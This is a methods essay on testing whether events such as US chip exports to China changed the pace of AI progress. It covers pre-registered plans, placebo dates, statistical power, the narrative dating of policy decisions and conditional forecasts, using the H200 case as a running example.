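The studies of the 2007 rule and the university computers are the most convincing in the table. They covered thousands of firms and 184 universities, and the researchers had good reasons to think the affected and unaffected institutions were otherwise alike. Neither study relied on surprise, so an analyst should look for a good comparison group before looking for a sudden event.

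An analyst could try this with the H200 chips that reached China from August 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu had approvals to buy Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had no known approvals. Models trained on the new chips have probably not appeared yet, so the analyst could write down a plan before seeing any results. The next seven steps use this case as an example.

### 1. Fix the test in advance

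The plan should state the event, the expected direction of the effect, the delay and the outcome. An analyst who leaves these open can keep trying combinations until one gives a significant result. Three possible starting dates, three delays and four outcomes allow 36 tests. If the event had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still look significant 84% of the time. Real tests overlap, so the risk is lower, but it's still far above the usual 5%.

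In a plan for the H200 case, researchers could define the event as the first deliveries in August 2026 and predict that companies with approvals will improve faster than those without. They could count models released from February 2027 to January 2029 and measure each company's progress by its best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They should also commit to using one edition of the index for all scores, since old scores can change.

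Plans are often too vague to check. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had AI models write 14,103 questions from the registered plans of 39 economics studies. Only 5,307 could be matched to a result in the finished papers, though many of the others were side questions that the researchers may never have meant to report. Even among 3,068 usable pairs of question and result, about half failed a check of how closely they matched.

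### 2. Check that the input moved

Only about a tenth of the chips that US officials approved for China seem to have arrived. If Alibaba never received its chips, its models can't be used to judge the chips' effect. The analyst should find out how much computing power each company actually gained, including chips it rents abroad, rather than how many chips it was licensed to buy.

That figure also helps to interpret the result. Suppose the computing power of the companies with approvals grows 40% more than that of the others, and their scores rise by 2 points more. Then:

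effect of compute = 2 ÷ ln(1.4) = 5.9 points per unit of the natural logarithm

This is close to the rough conversion of 6.5 used earlier, so the result would be plausible. If the scores had risen by 10 points more, something other than the chips would almost certainly have contributed. Economists call this calculation an instrumental-variables estimate. It assumes that the approvals affected scores only through computing power, which would be false if, for example, approved companies also found it easier to hire.

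If computing power didn't change, the analyst should stop there and report that the event never reached the developers.

### 3. Compare more and less exposed developers

Sorting companies into affected and unaffected wastes information. Baidu had approval for fewer chips than ByteDance, but they could matter more to Baidu if it started with far less computing power. A better measure of exposure is the number of chips a company could buy divided by what it already had. The analyst can then estimate:

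gain in score = a + b × exposure

Here b measures how much more the highly exposed companies gained. The exposure figures should date from before August 2026, because a company that does well later will buy more chips with the proceeds. With only seven companies, one lucky release could produce the whole result, so the analyst should repeat the estimate seven times, leaving out a different company each time.

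### 4. Check the trend before the event

If the exposed group was already pulling ahead or falling behind before the event, a later difference may just continue that trend. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used monthly US unemployment insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI started to rise in early 2022. The risk levelled off after ChatGPT came out that November, although many people blame ChatGPT for the weak job market in occupations that AI could affect.

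A simple comparison of the periods before and after November 2022 would have missed this. In Frank and colleagues' data, that comparison showed a large and highly significant effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's launch. The effect was no longer significant when they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, which the Federal Reserve had started raising in March 2022, eight months before the launch. They also mention the US research tax rule, which took effect in January 2022.

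AI may still have reduced employment among young workers. A payroll study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, even after they accounted for interest rates. But that gap widened gradually instead of opening in November 2022, when ChatGPT launched. Both studies suggest that the launch is a bad date for a before-and-after test.

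The same research shows how unequal follow-up can distort recent data. The records stopped in December 2024, so the researchers had observed the graduates of 2023 and 2024 for less time than earlier ones. Those who went into exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, which reversed the earlier pattern. But when the researchers counted only jobs that started within 12 months, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had still found work faster. In the H200 case, the analyst should follow every company for the same length of time, instead of stopping when one of them releases a strong model.

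For the H200 test, the analyst would compare the two groups' scores for each half-year from 2024 to mid-2026. If a change starts with the first public reports of a rule, companies may have reacted early. The analyst can then use the date of those reports instead, but only if the plan allowed for it.

### 5. Run placebo dates

A placebo test repeats the analysis at dates when nothing relevant happened, to show how unusual a result is. Analysts need this check because programs that search for breaks often find them in data that have none. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) ran such a test on the year 2022. It used US patents on AI and Google searches for AI terms, so it measures invention and public interest, not what AI models can do.

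For each month of 2022, they took about a year of data on either side and compared one model of the whole period with separate models for the two halves. A positive score meant that splitting the data at that month improved the fit. Four months had a milestone, such as the release of ChatGPT, and the other eight were placebos:

| Month in 2022 | Milestone | Score | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|
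| February | None | 0.358 | 1 |
| April | Image generator DALL-E 2 | 0.130 | 2 |
| October | White House AI Bill of Rights | −1.656 | 5 |
| August | Image generator Stable Diffusion | −3.130 | 9 |
| November | ChatGPT | −3.711 | 11 |

The strongest break came in a month without a milestone, and ChatGPT's month ranked 11th of 12. An analyst who had tested only April would have found a small break and might have attributed it to DALL-E 2. According to the paper's text, no milestone month made the top three, but its table ranks April second.

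The ranks also give a rough measure of chance:

chance = number of dates with a break at least as strong ÷ number of dates tested

For DALL-E 2, this is 2 ÷ 12, or 17%. With 12 dates, even first place would have given 8%, so a test needs at least 20 dates to reach the usual 5% threshold.

ChatGPT may have affected invention despite its low rank. The US patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing, and the data end in December 2023, so most inventions inspired by ChatGPT would have appeared too late to count. The placebo months were also an imperfect comparison, because every two-year window included ChatGPT's launch and the windows of neighbouring months shared nearly all their data.

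AI capability scores have the same problem. By the end of 2026, Epoch AI's regular data cover only two separate two-year windows. The H200 case allows a different placebo test. The analyst can calculate the effect for each of the 35 possible sets of four companies out of seven, as if that set had received the approvals. If the approvals had no effect, the chance that the real four would show the largest gain is 1 in 35, or about 3%. This figure would be exact only if officials had chosen the companies at random, but they mostly chose big ones.

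### 6. Look for a reversed effect

When an event is reversed, its effect should change, and the plan has to say how. Nvidia had again stopped shipping to China by mid-November 2026, but companies keep the chips they already have. Those with approvals should therefore keep their advantage, but it should stop growing after a delay of roughly six to twelve months.

With a single halt so soon after the first deliveries, the two effects will run into each other.

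### 7. Publish null results

Suppose analysts test 100 events, ten of which changed the pace of progress, and their tests detect a real effect one time in five. With the usual 5% threshold, they'll report about two real effects and four or five false ones. If they publish only those results, most of the published effects will be false.

A useful null result includes the range of effects that the test ruled out. Without that range, "We found no significant effect" could mean either that the event changed progress by less than 5% or that the test would have missed a change of 50%.

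### How large an effect could the data reveal?

The calculation in this section is illustrative. Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, individual releases scatter around the trend by 2 points, and eight releases follow the event, evenly spaced from the first day of a year to the last. The uncertainty in the new slope is:

standard error = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances from the average date)

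With dates in years, the sum is 0.86, so the standard error is 2 ÷ √0.86, or about 2.2 points a year.

For a test to detect a real change 80% of the time at the 5% significance threshold, the change must be about 2.8 standard errors. That is the sum of 1.96, the cutoff that limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for a real change to exceed the cutoff 80% of the time. Here that means a change of about 6 points a year, or 40%, so progress would have to slow from 15 points a year to 9 or speed up to 21.

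A second year helps because it doubles both the number of releases and the period they cover. With 16 releases over two years, the standard error falls to 0.8 and the minimum detectable effect falls to 2.3 points a year, or 15%.

These figures assume that the analyst knows the scatter and the earlier slope exactly, and that the errors of different releases are independent. None of this is quite true. Epoch AI estimated a slope of 15.5 points a year after the break of 2024, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. That corresponds to a standard error of about 1.5. Its analysis also contained only 17 record-setting models in four years, or about four a year instead of eight, and its fit statistics imply a scatter of nearly 3 points. Here is how the minimum detectable effect changes:

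| Assumptions | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 releases a year, scatter of 2, earlier slope known | 6.0 points (40%) | 2.3 points (15%) |
| Same, but earlier slope uncertain | 7.4 points (49%) | 4.8 points (32%) |
| 4 releases a year, scatter of 2.9, earlier slope known | 10.9 points (73%) | 4.4 points (29%) |
| Same, but earlier slope uncertain | 11.7 points (78%) | 6.1 points (41%) |

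Waiting for more models to come out after the event doesn't make the earlier slope any more certain, and that uncertainty alone keeps the smallest detectable change from falling below about 4.3 points a year, or 28%.

Errors also aren't independent, because successive models from one developer often share a base model and may all be unusually good at the same benchmarks. If half of each release's error carried over to the next one, the one-year minimum in the first row would rise from 40% to 52%. Effects that start late reduce power further, because the first few releases after the event won't reflect them.

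A weak test also exaggerates the effects it detects. If an event slowed progress by 10%, or 1.5 points a year, the one-year test in the first row would detect it only 11% of the time. The estimate would have to be at least 4.2 points, nearly three times the true effect, to count as significant.

The H200 comparison would be weak too. Suppose gains over the study period normally vary across companies with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference in average gains between a group of four companies and a group of three then has a standard error of 3.1 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 8.6 points. A 40% advantage in computing power should raise scores by only about 2.2 points. The test could rule out a very large effect from the chips, but it would probably miss a realistic one. This is another reason to measure computing power directly, since a 40% difference in computing power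 is much easier to detect than a 2-point difference in scores.

### Dating policy from documents

Whether an event was a surprise and whether it was independent of AI progress are separate questions. The Fable 5 suspension surprised users but was a response to the model itself. The research tax rule had nothing to do with AI, which makes it the better candidate for an exogenous event, provided the analyst allows for firms reacting during the four years of notice they had.

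Finding out why officials acted means reading what they wrote and said at the time. For *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, Romer and Romer (2023) read the minutes and transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's policy meetings from 1946 to 2016, at 50 to 100 pages a meeting, looking for decisions that were not responses to current or expected output. They needed such decisions because central banks usually raise interest rates in response to where they think the economy is going, so simply comparing rates and output mixes up cause and effect.

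A decision counted as a tightening only if officials believed that output was about normal, thought the existing rate of inflation was too high, and accepted that reducing it could lead to job losses. Only nine decisions in 70 years qualified, plus one in the opposite direction. About two years after such a tightening, unemployment was 1.6 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and output was 4.4% lower. Leaving out any one of the ten decisions barely changed the estimates for output and unemployment.

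Romer and Romer give four rules for this kind of work:

- Use a reliable source from the time of the decision, so that later events can't colour it.
- Decide what to look for before reading.
- Read the whole record with equal care, preferably with more than one reader.
- Publish the evidence for each classification.

An analyst of chip controls could sort US decisions in the same way. The analyst would exclude the H20 ban of April 2025, because it was a response to DeepSeek, and would also exclude the October 2022 controls if the documents showed that officials acted because they expected Chinese AI to advance. The analyst might keep the later decision to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, if trade and money were the reasons for it.

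The sources are the main difficulty. For decades, members of the Federal Reserve's committee didn't expect anyone to publish the detailed record of their meetings, so they had little reason to hide their motives. The Commerce Department, by contrast, writes its public explanations partly to persuade. Internal emails would be better evidence, but outsiders may not see them for years, if ever. Strict criteria could also leave nothing to study. The Federal Reserve made no qualifying decision between 1989 and 2016, and US officials have made only about seven major decisions on AI chips since 2022.

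Even careful reading may not settle whether a decision was independent. *Narrative and VAR approaches to monetary policy* (Leeper, 1997) found that past economic data could predict the dates in the Romers' original study, which suggests that officials had been responding to the economy. *Identification and the narrative approach* (Romer and Romer, 1997) replied that this link reflected overfitting. A model with enough variables can "predict" almost any handful of dates. The same argument would be hard to resolve for seven chip decisions, but an analyst should at least check whether those decisions tended to follow strong Chinese releases.

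An average over past events may also predict the next one poorly. The Romers tentatively identified another tightening in July 2022 and expected it to reduce output substantially in 2023 and 2024. The US economy grew by nearly 3% in each of those years. It might have grown faster without the higher rates, so this doesn't refute their estimate, but anyone who had used it as a forecast would have been too pessimistic.

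Researchers who use surprises in financial markets don't have to judge policymakers' motives, but the surprises are tiny. Romer and Romer cite a typical surprise of 0.05 percentage points around Federal Reserve announcements. Researchers would need many of these to learn how interest rates affect AI investment.

### Forecasts made before the event

People can also estimate an event's effect before it happens. For example, a forecaster can predict how many points will separate the best American and Chinese models at the end of 2028 if the US bans all sales of Nvidia chips to China in 2027, and how many if it doesn't. The difference looks like the expected effect of the ban, and nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the results.

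METR (2025) tried conditional questions in a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records at predicting other events, estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. The typical expert said 20% and the typical superforecaster 8%. When asked to assume that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, they said 20.5% and 18%.

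The condition in that study was a new AI ability, but forecasters could answer questions about export controls the same way. The pilot's numbers are not robust, because few people took part and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

Conditional forecasts have a more basic problem, which the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight explains in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. They give the chance of an outcome if we learn that an event has happened, but we want the chance of the outcome if someone makes the event happen. The two chances differ whenever the event reveals something else. For example, a ban on chip sales might reveal that officials had seen alarming evidence of Chinese progress.

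Suppose Chinese models will be either strong, trailing by two months, or weak, trailing by eight, with equal chances. A ban would add one month to the gap in both cases. Officials would impose it 80% of the time if the models are strong and 20% if they are weak. A perfectly rational forecaster would then say:

gap with a ban = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2 months

gap without a ban = 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 months

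The forecasts make it look as if the ban would help China catch up by 2.6 months, although the forecaster knows it would set China back by one month. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes the same error with an example in which a change of leader in North Korea affects both a US election and the risk of nuclear war.

The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using markets of this kind to make decisions, disagrees that this is a flaw. He argues that traders will settle on whichever estimate wins the most bets, and that decision makers should use that one. But he had warned in 2013 that prices can mislead when officials know things that traders don't. Someone choosing a policy may be able to manage that problem by letting well-informed people trade, but an analyst measuring the policy's effect still needs to separate it from what the decision reveals.

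If the Commerce Department chose among similar licence applications by lottery, analysts could infer nothing about the company or about Chinese AI from an approval, and they would have a real experiment to study. Governments seem unlikely to agree to this for advanced chips. A weaker remedy is to ask forecasters to estimate the ban's effect separately for each of several possible states of Chinese AI on the day of the decision.

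AI models are already good at forecasting the results of experiments. Vivalt gave them the plans of studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, the typical error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a guess based on the average result of the other studies. However, the models may do much worse on a chip ban, because 37 of the 39 studies Vivalt started with used random assignment, so the question of what a decision reveals hardly arose.

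Forecasts can also show how surprising an event was. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) assembles 1,260 AI policies and has models predict whether each will pass, using evidence dated before the decision. If such a model gave a law a 90% chance of passing, companies had probably prepared for it, and the analyst should look for effects before the vote. If it gave the law a 10% chance, the date of the vote is a reasonable starting point.

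Someone still has to ask the right questions early enough. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, says some important questions are hard to bet on because they are far off, conditional or difficult to settle. One of its examples is whether selling US chips to China will help China win the AI race. The race has no defined end, so a forecaster can't settle who has won. Everyone would agree on the answer to a much narrower question, such as how large the gap between the two countries is on a named edition of a public index on a fixed date.
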